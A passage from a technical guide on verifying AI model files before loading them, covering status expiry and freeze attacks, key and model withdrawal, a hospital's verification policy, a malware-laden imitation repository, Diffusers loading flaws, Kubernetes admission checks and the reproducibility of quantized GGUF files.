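A mirror can also withhold a new root file, and the hospital will then trust the old keys until the old root file expires, perhaps a year later. The laboratory can shorten this period by replacing the timestamp key whenever it issues a root file. A hospital that still has the old root file will then accept only timestamps signed with the retired key, and the last of those expires within 14 days.

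A hub could run the same system for many producers. Its targets role can delegate part of its authority, for example by letting the laboratory sign only for files whose path begins with "alder/". If the laboratory's keys are stolen, the hub removes the delegation in the next targets file.

These protections depend on the software that performs the checks. Cybersecurity Help lists a vulnerability in the Go version of TUF, which checked correctly for rollback only in the root role. A remote attacker could make users install older software even though the signatures and version numbers were all correct.

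### Expiry in the OpenSSF format

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, as its developers describe it, has no expiry or revocation field, and the additions that Maruseac and colleagues planned in 2025 don't include one. The documentation for version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's library describes no option for setting or checking one. CoSAI recommends the format but proposes no scheme for withdrawing models. The only expiry date in an OMS bundle is the certificate's, if there is one, and this shouldn't be used to judge the model's age.

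A producer could put a date in the annotations once the library supports them, but a separate status file would be better. If the model's signature covered the date, the laboratory would have to re-sign the manifest every week, and everyone who had copied the old bundle would have to replace it. With TUF, alder-7b.sig stays the same for years and only the small files around it change.

### Choosing how long a status lasts

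A shorter profile lifetime lets operators notice a freeze sooner, but it gives the laboratory less time to repair its own systems before operators start rejecting a good model.

Suppose Alder-7B's status lasts 14 days and the laboratory reissues it every 7. The laboratory issues a status on day 0, then withdraws the model on day 3 and publishes the withdrawal at once. A hospital with an honest connection learns of the withdrawal at its next check. A mirror that has frozen a hospital's view can keep presenting the status from day 0 until it expires on day 14, which hides the withdrawal for 11 days.

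Now suppose there is no attack, but the laboratory's signing server fails on day 7, just before the next renewal. The status from day 0 is valid until day 14. If the laboratory hasn't repaired the server by then, healthy operators are locked out.

Let L be the lifetime of the status, R the time between renewals, and t the time from the last renewal to the withdrawal. Then:

- a frozen mirror can hide the withdrawal for L − t
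- the publisher can be offline for at least L − R before it locks anyone out

The longest possible concealment is L, because the withdrawal can come right after a renewal. If withdrawals are equally likely at any time between renewals, the average is L − R/2, or 10.5 days in this example. L is the sum of the guaranteed repair time (L − R) and the time between renewals (R), so a laboratory that wants a week to repair its server cannot limit concealment to less than a week, however often it renews.

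| Lifetime L | Renewal interval R | Longest concealment | Guaranteed repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 days | 30 days | 23 days |
| 14 days | 7 days | 14 days | 7 days |
| 14 days | 1 day | 14 days | 13 days |
| 8 days | 1 day | 8 days | 7 days |
| 2 days | 1 day | 2 days | 1 day |

An 8-day expiry period with daily renewal limits concealment better than a 14-day period with weekly renewal, and allows the same repair time. However, it requires an automated server to sign every day, so the signing key must always be available. TUF's timestamp role exists for this purpose.

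The formulas assume that the hospital checks the status continuously. If it checks once a day, it might accept the old status just before it expires and not check again until the next day, so the 11 days become 12. If it checks only when the server restarts, and the server runs for six months without restarting, a withdrawn model could stay in use for all six, even with an honest mirror. The laboratory can also add a delay, because withdrawing a model in the TUF arrangement above takes two people with offline keys, and they might not be available on a Sunday.

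Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls regular renewals, or "heartbeats", by far the most controversial part of TUF's design, because they address a fairly narrow threat. A status that lasts several months is probably enough for a hobbyist's model with no serious use. Weekly or daily renewal is easier to justify for Alder-7B in a hospital, where a withdrawal might concern wrong doses.

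### Three tiers of keys

Sharif's Internet-Draft, which also proposed the chain of records from training data to answers, addresses the problem through keys. It mainly covers providers that run a model as a service and sign each answer.

| Tier | Lifetime | What the key signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Provider root key | years | the model signing keys |
| 2. Model signing key, one per model family | months | records of weights and deployments |
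| 3. Inference signing key, one per running copy | days to weeks | answers |

The provider keeps the root key in a hardware security module. It publishes its public keys at a fixed web address as a JSON Web Key Set, a standard format. Inference keys should change at least monthly. The provider adds a new key to the set before using it and leaves the old one there for a recommended 30 days so users can still check recent answers. It then moves the old key to an archive. If a key signs for a month, users can therefore accept it for about two months.

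The draft also recommends rejecting an answer whose timestamp is more than 300 seconds off. This suits a live check, but an auditor who examines a week-old answer during the 30 days will have to skip the timestamp test.

If somebody steals an inference key, the provider immediately removes it from the set and publishes a signed revocation notice at a second fixed address. Users who look up the key won't find it, and must reject the answers it signed. They must reject even genuine answers from before the theft, because the draft gives no way to tell them from forged ones.

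The draft gives the published key set no expiry date. An attacker who can interfere with the connection could therefore use the freeze attack here too, by showing a user an old copy that still contains the stolen key and withholding the revocation notice. Signing the key set with a version number and a short lifetime, as TUF does for its files, would limit this attack. The draft also has no notice for a stolen model signing key, or for withdrawing a model or a claim about one.

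### Withdrawing a key, a model or a claim

| What the laboratory withdraws | Reason (invented) | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| A signing key | a thief copied it in May | signatures that a trusted timestamp places before the theft |
| Alder-7B 1.0 | it recommends dangerous doses | the key, and every other version |
| The 71% test score | the training data contained the test questions | the model's signature and all its other claims |

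Withdrawing a key should not invalidate everything the laboratory signed with it. A proposal posted to a mailing list in January 2026 (Openwall, 2026) would include in each revocation the time of the last signature known to precede the theft. If that time is 4 May, operators can keep using Alder-7B 1.0, which has a timestamp from 2 March. If the laboratory signed version 1.1 with the same key on 12 May, it has to sign that version again with a new key, because operators can't tell the laboratory's signature from the thief's.

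The signing time must come from an independent authority. Thistle's signatures contain a time, but the signer supplies it, so a thief with the key could write any date. A stored-key signature in OMS has no timestamp, so an operator who learns of a theft would have to reject every signature from that key until the producer had replaced them. If the producer doesn't know when the theft happened, it should choose an early date, even though it will then have to re-sign more models.

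Sigstore has no lasting key to revoke, but an intruder can take over the release workflow for a few days. The operator then needs a rule that rejects signatures made under the workflow's identity between two dates. Recovery is easier than with a stolen key file, because the laboratory can check the public log to see exactly what the intruder signed.

A laboratory may withdraw a model even though the signature is valid and the files are exactly the ones it released. The notice should identify the model by its root digest, give the reason, and name a replacement, so that a hospital using the model knows whether to stop it immediately or replace it at the next maintenance.

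The withdrawal notice won't automatically reach the hospital in the running example, which uses a quantized copy with different digests. The hospital's software will find the withdrawal only if the third party recorded the original's root digest and the software also checks the original's status. Otherwise, the third party has to withdraw its own copy, which it may have stopped maintaining long ago.

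A claim can become false while the model remains useful. CoSAI says the producer evaluated the signed claims when it generated the signature, which in effect means they were true to the producer's knowledge at that time. If the medical test turns out to have been in the training data, the laboratory should withdraw the attestation of the 71% score and leave the manifest in place, which is simple only if the score has its own signature.

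The party that signed a claim should be the one to withdraw it. If an outside tester retracts a score, the laboratory must not be able to suppress the retraction, so the tester needs its own status file. After a retraction, a hospital that requires a score of at least 65% should treat the requirement as unmet, even though the old attestation still has a valid signature.

### Devices that miss an update

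TUF reports an expired file but leaves the response to the application. The right response depends on what the model is for. A withdrawal means that the producer considers the model unsafe, whereas after an expiry the operator knows only that no recent news has arrived, which could be due to an attack or a broken cable. If the hospital follows a rule that shuts the model down on expiry, an attacker who can block the connection can trigger that shutdown within 14 days.

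A server that drafts letters can stop, since staff can write letters themselves. But if a device in an ambulance uses a model to read heart traces, stopping it during a call could do more harm than running a model with an outdated status. For a fixed grace period, the device could keep using the model it has already verified, show a warning, and refuse to install any other model. The grace period adds to the time an attacker can hide a withdrawal. With 30 days of grace, the withdrawal on day 3 could stay hidden for 41 days instead of 11.

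If a device is offline on a known schedule, such as on a ship that is away for two months, a 90-day status is better than a 14-day one, which would expire during the trip and which the crew would learn to ignore. Somebody can also carry a new status file to an isolated site on a USB stick. The file is only a few kilobytes, and its signature lets the site detect any changes made on the way.

Every expiry check depends on the device's clock, and TUF lists incorrect clocks as an open problem. If a flat battery resets the clock to 2020, a status from 2026 will seem to have years left. The device can limit the error by storing the latest time it has seen in a verified record and refusing to run if its clock is set earlier than that.

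The device should also keep its expired files. VMware, describing tests of TUF software, points out that a client still needs its expired local files when it fetches new ones. The expired files contain the last version numbers the device accepted. If a technician deletes them to get a clean start, a mirror can offer any older version whose status hasn't yet expired, and the device will have no record of a newer one.

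## Checking the profile before the model is loaded

The hospital now has the files for the invented model Alder-7B, the laboratory's signature bundle and a recent status file. Before loading the weights, its software has to confirm that these belong together and that the hospital wants to run this model. For now, we assume the hospital runs the original release, because a quantized copy needs extra rules about its parent.

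### The order of the checks

1. Fetch the signature bundle and the current status file.
2. Verify the signature on the statement, along with the certificate and the log entry.
3. Compare the signer's identity and login provider with the ones the hospital expects.
4. Check that the status file hasn't expired and doesn't list the model as withdrawn.
5. Hash every file in the manifest and compare the digests.
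6. Look for files in the directory that the manifest doesn't list.
7. Apply the rest of the verification policy, such as permitted file formats and required test scores.
8. Load the files just checked, or refuse and record which check failed.

The steps before hashing need only a few kilobytes of data, so the hospital can reject a forgery before it downloads 14 GB of weights. CoSAI puts the identity before the signature, which makes sense for a person writing a policy, but a program has to verify the certificate before it can rely on the name in it.

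The `model_signing verify` command checks the signature, the identity, the digests and the unlisted files. The hospital's own software has to check the status and the rest of the policy, and act on the result. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a guide for users of its packaged models, any mismatch makes the command exit with a non-zero code, which is how a program usually reports failure to the script that started it. A start-up script that ignores this code will load the altered model.

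Some options weaken the check. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies the OMS format to skills, which are directories of instructions and scripts for AI agents. Its `--ignore-unsigned-files` option lets a directory pass even if it contains unsigned files. The document recommends the strict check for production unless there is a documented reason to allow such files. IBM's command for its Granite models ignores only two named paths that git creates. This is safer because a new file anywhere else still fails the check.

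For the signature to cover the running model, the command must also check the directory that the inference software reads. In NVIDIA's guide for models, the operator downloads the weights into a new directory and verifies them there. The inference software downloads its own copy, and the guide has no step for making it use the verified one. The software compares its downloads with built-in checksums, but NVIDIA describes these as separate from the signature.

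### The hospital's policy

The hospital should write down its rules before it needs them. The example policy for Alder-7B below uses an invented format and invented values, which the hospital would have to translate into settings for its own software.

```yaml
model: "Alder-7B 1.0"
root_digest: "sha256 5be0…93c4"
signer:
  identity: "the laboratory's release workflow, main branch"
  login_provider: "GitHub Actions"
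  comparison: exact
status:
  source: "the laboratory's own address"
  if_withdrawn: stop
  if_expired: "7 days' grace for the installed copy"
files:
  unlisted: refuse
  skipped: ["alder-7b.sig"]
  formats: [safetensors, json, jinja]
required_claims:
  - claim: "training record"
    signer: "the laboratory's training cluster"
    unknown_parameters: refuse
  - claim: "medical test score of at least 65%"
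    signer: "the laboratory"
  - claim: "passed the safety test"
    signer: "the outside tester"
any_other_failure_or_error: refuse
exceptions: "two named people, in writing, 30 days at most"
```

The policy specifies the root digest as well as the signer, because a signature check alone would accept an older release. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that whoever controls the storage could also substitute a different model from the same laboratory. He suggests comparing the model's name, and its version if available, with those in the signed statement. OMS has no version field yet, so the root digest is the safer choice for a hospital that runs one model.

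Once the digest is in the policy, the hospital could detect a changed file without the signature. But it needs the signature when it first enters the digest and each time the laboratory releases a new version. A company that runs hundreds of models may find these updates too much work. It could instead accept any release that has a current status and comes from the expected signer, and rely on the status file to exclude old versions.

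Some rules apply regardless of what the laboratory signed. CoSAI gives the example of a ban on pickle files, even those with valid signatures. The list of formats above also excludes pickle files, along with Python code. The policy does not allow any unknown parameter in the training record, although SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* lets the check ignore parameters on an approved list.

Anyone who can edit the policy can bypass all of these checks, so the hospital should store it separately from the model files and have a second person approve each change.

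### Why a valid signature is not enough

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its Hugging Face repository is openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May HiddenLayer identified an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the forgers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The readme's one difference was an instruction to run a program from the repository. On Windows, that program installed software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

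The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. The evidence is strong for the likes, since 657 of the 667 came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname with three digits. HiddenLayer offers no similar analysis of the downloads. A genuine download also doesn't mean somebody ran the program, so the download count is a poor guide to the number of victims.

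HiddenLayer doesn't mention a signature, but the forgers could easily have added one. They could have opened a new email account, logged in to Sigstore and signed every file in the repository, including the malicious program. Only comparing the signer's identity with OpenAI's would then have exposed the forgery.

Stored keys need the same comparison. OpenTitan, an open design for security chips, checks the first programs a computer runs at startup. Each program comes with a public key, but according to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, the chip accepts only the authorized keys in its own one-time programmable memory.

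The expected identity has to come from outside the repository. If a user had copied it from the forged page, the check would have succeeded against the forgers' address. IBM avoids this by publishing the identity and login provider for Granite on its own website. The comparison should be exact, because a rule that accepts any address containing "openai" would also accept a stranger's address that contains the word. It should also cover the login provider, since another provider might vouch for an account with the same name.

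The verifier must also come from outside the model's repository. In the forged repository, the function that fetched the malware had a name that suggested a checksum test. Users should therefore not run any program from a model's directory until an independent tool has checked the signer and the files.

### When the library loads something else

Files can change after they are checked but before they are loaded. In July 2026, Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran disclosed a flaw of this kind, and several related ones, in Diffusers (*FaceHugger*, 2026). Diffusers is a Hugging Face library for models that generate images, video and audio, and has about 7 million downloads a month.

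Some models come with their own Python code. Diffusers is supposed to run this code only if the user has allowed it through the `trust_remote_code` setting. The library requested the configuration file and used it to decide whether the model needed this permission. It then requested the rest of the repository separately, without repeating the check. Unless the user had specified a revision, each request fetched the latest version. If the repository changed between the two requests, Diffusers ran code from a different version than the one it had checked.

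Zaban and Shani put the gap at about 0.3 seconds. They consider it infeasible to attack every new download, but a popular model is downloaded so often that some downloads would fall within the gap.

The two requests explain only CVE-2026-45804, although they were blamed for all the flaws, including in the press. The other flaws could be exploited even if the repository never changed. In some cases, the check and the loading code applied different rules to the same files, or the check looked at the wrong repository. In others, the library skipped the check because the model was already on disk, so someone who verified a local copy and then loaded it could lose all the protection of `trust_remote_code`.

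Diffusers 0.38.0 fixes the flaws by moving the check to the point where the library loads the custom code. Zaban and Shani date this version to 30 April 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* to 1 May. Users had almost three months to upgrade before the technical details appeared. The maintainers advised those who couldn't upgrade to search local copies for unexpected Python files, among other steps (The Hacker News, 2026). Comparing the directory with a signed manifest automates this search.

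Zaban and Shani also recommend pinning a revision. This works best with a commit hash, since a branch can move. Pinning keeps the version from changing between the requests, but it doesn't help if the pinned version is malicious.

Transformers, which the hospital might use to load Alder-7B, has a related flaw. After a user agrees to run a model's code, the library may fetch a newer version of that code than the one it first looked up. It prints a warning but still runs the newer code. Zaban and Shani report that Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, but they don't name a version that fixes it.

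The hospital can protect itself without waiting for a fix. It should download the complete release into an empty directory, make the directory read-only, verify it, and load the model from there with network access switched off. The library then can't fetch anything the hospital hasn't checked.

### Checking models on a cluster

Large operators often run models on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many servers. Kubernetes starts programs in pods, which are groups of containers (packaged programs) that can share storage. An admission check can refuse a request for a new pod before anything starts. Many operators already use admission checks to accept only signed container images, so this would be a convenient place to check models too.

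Kliukovkin's July 2026 study examines where this works in KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes. An admission check covers only the request. It can protect the model if the request contains a digest and Kubernetes itself fetches the matching files. If a program inside the pod downloads the model instead, the check finishes before the download starts.

| Delivery path | What fetches the model | Copy kept on the server | Admission check can bind the request to the bytes | Status in July 2026 |
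|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelcar, an image that runs as a container beside the inference program | container runtime | yes | yes | already in KServe |
| Image volume, an image attached as read-only storage | Kubernetes | yes | yes | merged into KServe |
| Image downloaded inside the pod | KServe's storage initializer | no | no | under review |
| Files from object storage or a hub | KServe's storage initializer | no | no | already in KServe, and the usual method |

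The storage initializer is a program that downloads the model before the inference program starts. Both "yes" entries in the admission column are true only if the request names the image by digest, because someone can move a tag to a different image. Current admission tools also need special configuration to find the digest of an image volume. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the guide to its preview of the signing tool, describes an option for checking that local files match a signed image, which is useful after unpacking the image.

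Kliukovkin timed three of the paths, leaving out the one still under review. The test files were 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of 16-bit models with about 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The 14 GB files correspond to Alder-7B. Each entry in the table is the median time until the service made its first prediction, over ten runs, or five for the largest files.

| Path | Start | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
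|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | first | 38.6 s | 443.4 s | 4,585.5 s |
| Image volume | later | 11.5 s | 11.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Modelcar | first | 59.6 s | 363.3 s | 4,603.0 s |
| Modelcar | later | 15.4 s | 15.2 s | 15.8 s |
| Object storage | first | 39.6 s | 137.8 s | 2,318.8 s |
| Object storage | later | 30.0 s | 128.4 s | 2,441.6 s |

When the server already held the 140 GB image, a new pod was ready in 11.7 seconds. With object storage, the pod had to download everything again, which took 40.7 minutes. The first start was slower with images, taking twice as long at 140 GB, because the container runtime writes the image to disk and then unpacks it.

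The ratio of 208 would be much smaller for a real language model. The test files consisted of random data and a tiny working model, so the service never had to read 140 GB of weights. At the disk's 125 MiB per second, reading them would take about 18 minutes. Adding this to both times gives roughly 18 minutes against 59, which is still a saving of 40 minutes but only a threefold difference. Kliukovkin wrote the code for both newer paths, so he isn't a neutral judge of them, though he has published his data and test programs.

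### The cost of hashing a download

For files from object storage or a hub, Kliukovkin proposes checking digests and OMS signatures in the storage initializer, since it is the only part of KServe that handles every byte. The proposal was still under review in July 2026. He measured the overhead that SHA-256 hashing would add.

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
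| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s (7.0% more) | 3,406.8 s (53.4% more) |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, because the processor was waiting for data anyway. A separate pass added almost 20 minutes for the 140 GB files, because they didn't fit in the machine's 32 GB of memory and the program had to read them from disk again. These downloads ran at 60 to 75 MB per second. If a connection delivered several gigabytes per second, one core might not hash the data fast enough to keep up. Kliukovkin didn't measure the signature check, but the time it takes doesn't grow with the size of the model.

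He concludes that the initializer must not hash in a separate pass. This is right for speed, but a hash computed during the download describes the files as they arrived. Somebody could still change them on disk before the inference program loads them, which is why CoSAI wants another check just before loading. The inference program could do this with little extra work by hashing the weights as it reads them into memory and refusing requests until the digests match.

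### Refusing or only warning

Kliukovkin's proposal offers an enforcing mode and a warning mode. The enforcing mode fails closed, so the pod doesn't start if a digest is wrong, the bundle is missing, the verifier crashes or the source of trusted keys is unreachable. Errors have to count as failures because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise get past the check just by deleting the signature.

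In warning mode the model starts even if the check fails, and KServe reports the result in its status messages and monitoring data. Kliukovkin says this mode doesn't guarantee integrity, and intends it as a temporary stage for operators who already run many models. The hospital could use it for 30 days to find out which models would fail. It should set the end date at the start, because staff who see the same warnings every day will stop reading them. Under the proposal, each team on a cluster can switch to enforcement at a different time, but only a cluster administrator can relax a team's setting.

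The main argument against enforcement is that an attacker who can delete a signature can keep the model from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this risk. A hospital can reduce it by keeping a verified copy of the model and its bundle on its own storage. An attacker at the hub can then block new installations but can't stop the hospital from restarting the model it already has.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that inserts a verification step into a pod and stops the pod from starting if verification fails. The add-on does this only for pods created with a particular label. If a developer forgets the label, the model starts unchecked and without a warning, so the hospital needs a separate admission rule that rejects any unlabelled pod on its model servers. The add-on was alpha software when Sigstore introduced it.

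### Changes after the check

Kubernetes runs the verification step when a pod starts. If the inference program later crashes, Kubernetes can restart that container alone, and the program reads the stored files again without a new check, possibly months after the verification. To avoid this, the hospital can replace the whole pod after a crash or use an inference program that hashes the weights each time it loads them.

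An operator may want to store earlier results to avoid hashing the same model at every start. Kliukovkin recommends storing them by digest and never by web address, because the files at an address can change. But a stored result shows only that files with that digest once passed, so the operator still needs a way to confirm that the files on disk have that digest now.

Other containers in the pod can also reach the shared storage. A container that collects logs might have write access to the model's directory by mistake, and an administrator who can run commands inside the pod could edit the chat template. KServe gives the inference program read-only access, but this doesn't restrict the other containers. The hospital should make the directory read-only for every container except the one that downloads the model, and limit who can run commands in the pod.

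Kliukovkin mentions that Sigstore's add-on has a prototype mode that keeps verifying the files while the model runs. This shortens the time an altered file can go unnoticed. It would still miss a file that somebody changed and restored between checks, and a change on disk doesn't affect weights already in memory.

### Failures and responses

The hospital's staff need to know what each failure means, because the same refusal can result from an attack or from a damaged download.

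| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No signature bundle | the tool finds no file to verify | refuse, look for the bundle at the producer's own address, and otherwise treat the model as unsigned |
| Invalid signature | verification fails before any hashing | fetch the bundle from another source, and tell the producer if it fails again |
| Unexpected signer | the signature is valid but the identity or login provider differs | refuse, and look for an announced change on the producer's website, not on the model's page |
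| Expired status | the date has passed | start the grace period, install nothing new, and find out whether the connection or the producer's server is at fault |
| Withdrawn model | the status file marks it as withdrawn | follow the notice, and stop at once if it concerns safety |
| Changed or missing file | a digest differs or an entry has no file, which some versions of the tool report as "Signature mismatch" | download the release again into an empty directory, and keep the old files for investigation |
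| Unlisted file | the directory contains a path that isn't in the manifest | refuse, and find out who added the file before deleting it |
| Missing claim or low score | the signature and files pass but the policy check fails | refuse, or have two named people approve a temporary exception |
| Verifier error | the check ends without a result | refuse, repair the verifier and run it again |
| Check never ran | the model is running but the log has no verification result | stop the pod, add the missing label and create the pod again |
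| File changed after the check | often nothing, until someone hashes the files again | replace the pod from a verified copy, and review who had write access |

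## Binding altered models to their source

The hospital in the running example uses a third party's quantized copy of the invented Alder-7B, a single GGUF file of about 4 GB that the laboratory's signature doesn't cover. The checks described so far would reject this file even if the third party had quantized the model honestly.

### Why the original signature stops applying

A digest can show that two files are identical, but not that one is a smaller or improved version of the other. The original signature therefore no longer covers a model once any of its files change.

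| Change | Effect on the files | Can somebody else repeat it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | the same numbers in a different layout | usually, with the same version of the converter |
| Quantization | fewer bits for each weight | only with the exact recipe, calibration data and build of the program |
| Merge | a calculation combines the weights of several models | yes, if the record gives the parts, the order and the settings |
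| Adapter | the base files stay the same, but a small extra file changes the answers | there is nothing to repeat unless somebody merges the adapter into the base |
| Fine-tuning | more training changes the weights | rarely |

Adding even an adapter changes the release's root digest, because the manifest needs another entry. The original signature still covers the base files, but not the combination of base model and adapter that the hospital uses.

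Fine-tuning is the hardest change to repeat. Spoczynski and Melara point out that training pipelines involve random processes, depend on datasets and are optimized for particular hardware, all of which make them hard to repeat exactly. An operator usually has to rely on a signed training record for a fine-tuned model, or on hardware that can attest to the training.

CoSAI wants producers to sign every model they derive from another, whatever technique they use. The techniques it lists include distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one without reusing any of the large model's files.

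### What the new signature proves

If the third party signs its copy of Alder-7B, the hospital knows who published it. But the signature check would still succeed if the third party had added a backdoor before signing or quantized a different model.

Adding the laboratory's root digest, 5be0…93c4, to the third party's record doesn't prove that the altered model came from the laboratory's model. CoSAI writes that a new signature extends the model's lineage, and suggests that a producer copy the information it has verified about the parent into the new model's record. This makes the third party accountable for naming the wrong parent, but doesn't prevent it from signing a false claim.

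To connect the copy to its source, somebody has to make the copy again, which is called re-derivation. They download the original, verify the laboratory's signature, quantize the weights in the same way, and compare the digest of the result with that of the published copy. If the two match, the copy derives from the signed source, and nobody has to trust the third party about that step. Programmers have long done the same with software, and volunteers can now rebuild over 96% of the packages in one release of the Linux distribution Debian and get identical bytes.

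### How many published copies anyone can check

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, preprint, October 2026) measures how far AI models are from that. Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that held no GGUF weight file, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each repository, preferably in Q4_K_M, a popular format that stores most weights in about 4 bits. They downloaded only its header, 8 to 16 MB, because the header contains the file's metadata.

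They then asked whether the publisher had disclosed four things:

- the full-precision source weights
- the quantization program and its version
- the calibration data, if the publisher used any
- the environment, meaning how and for what kind of processor somebody had compiled the program

None of the 198 repositories passed. The source weights and calibration data were obtainable for 148 of them, or for 111 if the repository itself had to contain a full-precision file. The figure of 148 is an upper bound, because for a fine-tuned model it may count the parent's weights. None of the repositories fully documented the environment. Nineteen of the publishers' pages named the release of llama.cpp, the main program for making GGUF files, and 18 of those came from two publishers' standard templates. No page stated the compiler, the type of processor or the floating-point setting that turned out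 to matter most.

### Four repositories, made again

Liu and Tsai then tried to re-derive eight files from four of the repositories. The publisher bartowski had made all four from Qwen models and had disclosed the full-precision file, the calibration data and the llama.cpp release, which is more than most publishers disclose. For each model, they tested the Q4_K_M file and one in Q8_0, which uses about 8 bits per weight. They compared only the digests of the tensors, because the metadata includes the calibration file's location on the publisher's disk.

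| File | Matching tensors with the published information (x86) | With the missing inputs, x86 | With the missing inputs, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B and 2B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 each | all | all |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 341 of 441 | all | all |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 at best | 141 of 339 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B and 2B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 each | all | 334 of 335 each |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 393 of 441 | all | all |
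| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | all | all | all |

With the published information, only one of the eight files matched. After two missing inputs were supplied, seven matched on x86 processors (made by Intel and AMD) and five on arm64 processors (used in Apple's computers).

One missing input was the recipe, the list of number formats for the individual tensors. In its Q4_K_M versions of the Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had kept some tensors at full precision and given others 5, 6 or 8 bits, although the name suggests a single format. The standard Q4_K_M setting assigns formats differently. Liu and Tsai could read the actual list from the published file's header. They then tested all 23 formats the publisher offers for the 0.8B model, and reproduced none from the name alone but all 23 with the recipe. For an IBM Granite model from the same publisher, using the recipe raised the number of matching tensors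 from 263 to all 363.

The other missing input was a compiler setting. Its default happened to be right on x86, but on arm64 no Q4_K_M file of a Qwen3.5 model matched until the setting was changed.

Liu and Tsai failed to reproduce the 7B model. The publisher made it with an older llama.cpp release whose build depends on the exact processor of the machine that compiles it, and none of the six configurations they tried matched the publisher's. On arm64, the two smallest Q8_0 files each failed to match because of one tensor, in which blocks of zeros had different codes for the same value. Their digests differed even though the models would have given identical answers.

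When llama.cpp makes a Q4_K_M file, it can use an importance matrix, a file of estimates of how much each weight matters, computed by running the model over sample text (the calibration data). Liu and Tsai recomputed this matrix for the 0.8B model from the same text with the same llama.cpp release, and none of its 186 entries was identical to the published one. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to release the matrix itself, not just a link to the sample text.

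For one other repository, a 1.5B model, they were able to reproduce an earlier step. Converting the original developer's safetensors checkpoint to a 16-bit GGUF file gave exactly the published tensors, and the metadata also matched when they used the right version of the converter.

### Why a compiler setting changes the weights

Quantizing a model to Q4_K_M involves more than simple rounding, so the result may not be the same everywhere. The program divides the weights into small blocks and stores a 4-bit code for each weight and a scale for each block. A weight is roughly the scale times the code, so with a scale of 0.02 the code 7 stands for 0.14. Some blocks also have an offset. The program chooses each scale by trying several candidates and keeping the one with the smallest total error.

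That search involves many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some processors can either round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or round only once at the end. In three-digit arithmetic with a = 1.23, b = 4.56 and c = −5.60, the exact product is 5.6088. Rounding it first gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. If two candidate scales are almost equally good, a difference like this can change which one is chosen, and the codes for the whole block may change with it.

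Programmers call the combined form contraction, and the compiler decides whether to use it. In Liu and Tsai's tests, the arm64 builds used it by default and the ordinary x86 builds of recent releases did not. When they quantized one 1.5B model in four formats on both kinds of machine, three of the four files differed between machines. After they switched contraction off with `-ffp-contract=off`, all four matched. Ten repetitions with one program on one machine always produced the same bytes, so a publisher who tests only on their own computer won't notice the problem.

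The same problem has occurred in other fields. *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour*, a developer's report from the mobile network standards body 3GPP, says that Apple's compiler turned contraction on by default from version 14 and a project's output then stopped being bit-exact. It proposes the same option as a remedy.

Switching contraction off seems not to reduce quality. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, at 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with the default, a difference within measurement error. They tested one model and one format. A proposal to make the setting standard in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

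### What the zero means

None of the 198 files passed, because no publisher had described the build environment. GGUF has no standard field for it, so publishers would have had to record it somewhere else. This result doesn't show that the files are impossible to reproduce or that anyone has tampered with them.

A verifier can also guess the environment and see whether the digests match. Three of the 198 files, the Q4_K_M versions of the three Qwen3.5 models, can be re-derived this way on an x86 machine, so the true rate is at least 3 in 198. How much higher it is is unknown, because Liu and Tsai tried only a handful of repositories, all from one unusually open publisher. They also haven't shown that the environment affects the result for 44 of the 198 files, since those use simpler, unquantized or custom formats.

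Operators need to distinguish a missing record from a failed match. If an operator without a record guesses how a file was made and the digest matches, the guess is as good as a record, because nobody could produce a matching digest by accident. A mismatch is ambiguous. Liu and Tsai made the 1.5B model's file four times, using two settings on each of two machines, and honestly produced three different files, none of which matched the published one. A hospital that gets a mismatch therefore can't tell whether the publisher was dishonest or used a different compiler.

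### A record that others can test

Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a record of five inputs: the digest of the source weights, the recipe, the calibration data, the environment, and the tokenizer and template. They note that SLSA's provenance format has places for these but doesn't require anyone to fill them in. The third party's record for Alder-7B might look like this, with invented values and shortened type names.

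```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "Alder-7B Q4_K_M",
      "digest": { "sha256": "c83a…26d1" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "GGUF quantization v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "preset": "Q4_K_M",
        "quantizer": "llama.cpp b10448",
        "compiler": "gcc, x86-64",
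        "options": "-ffp-contract=off"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
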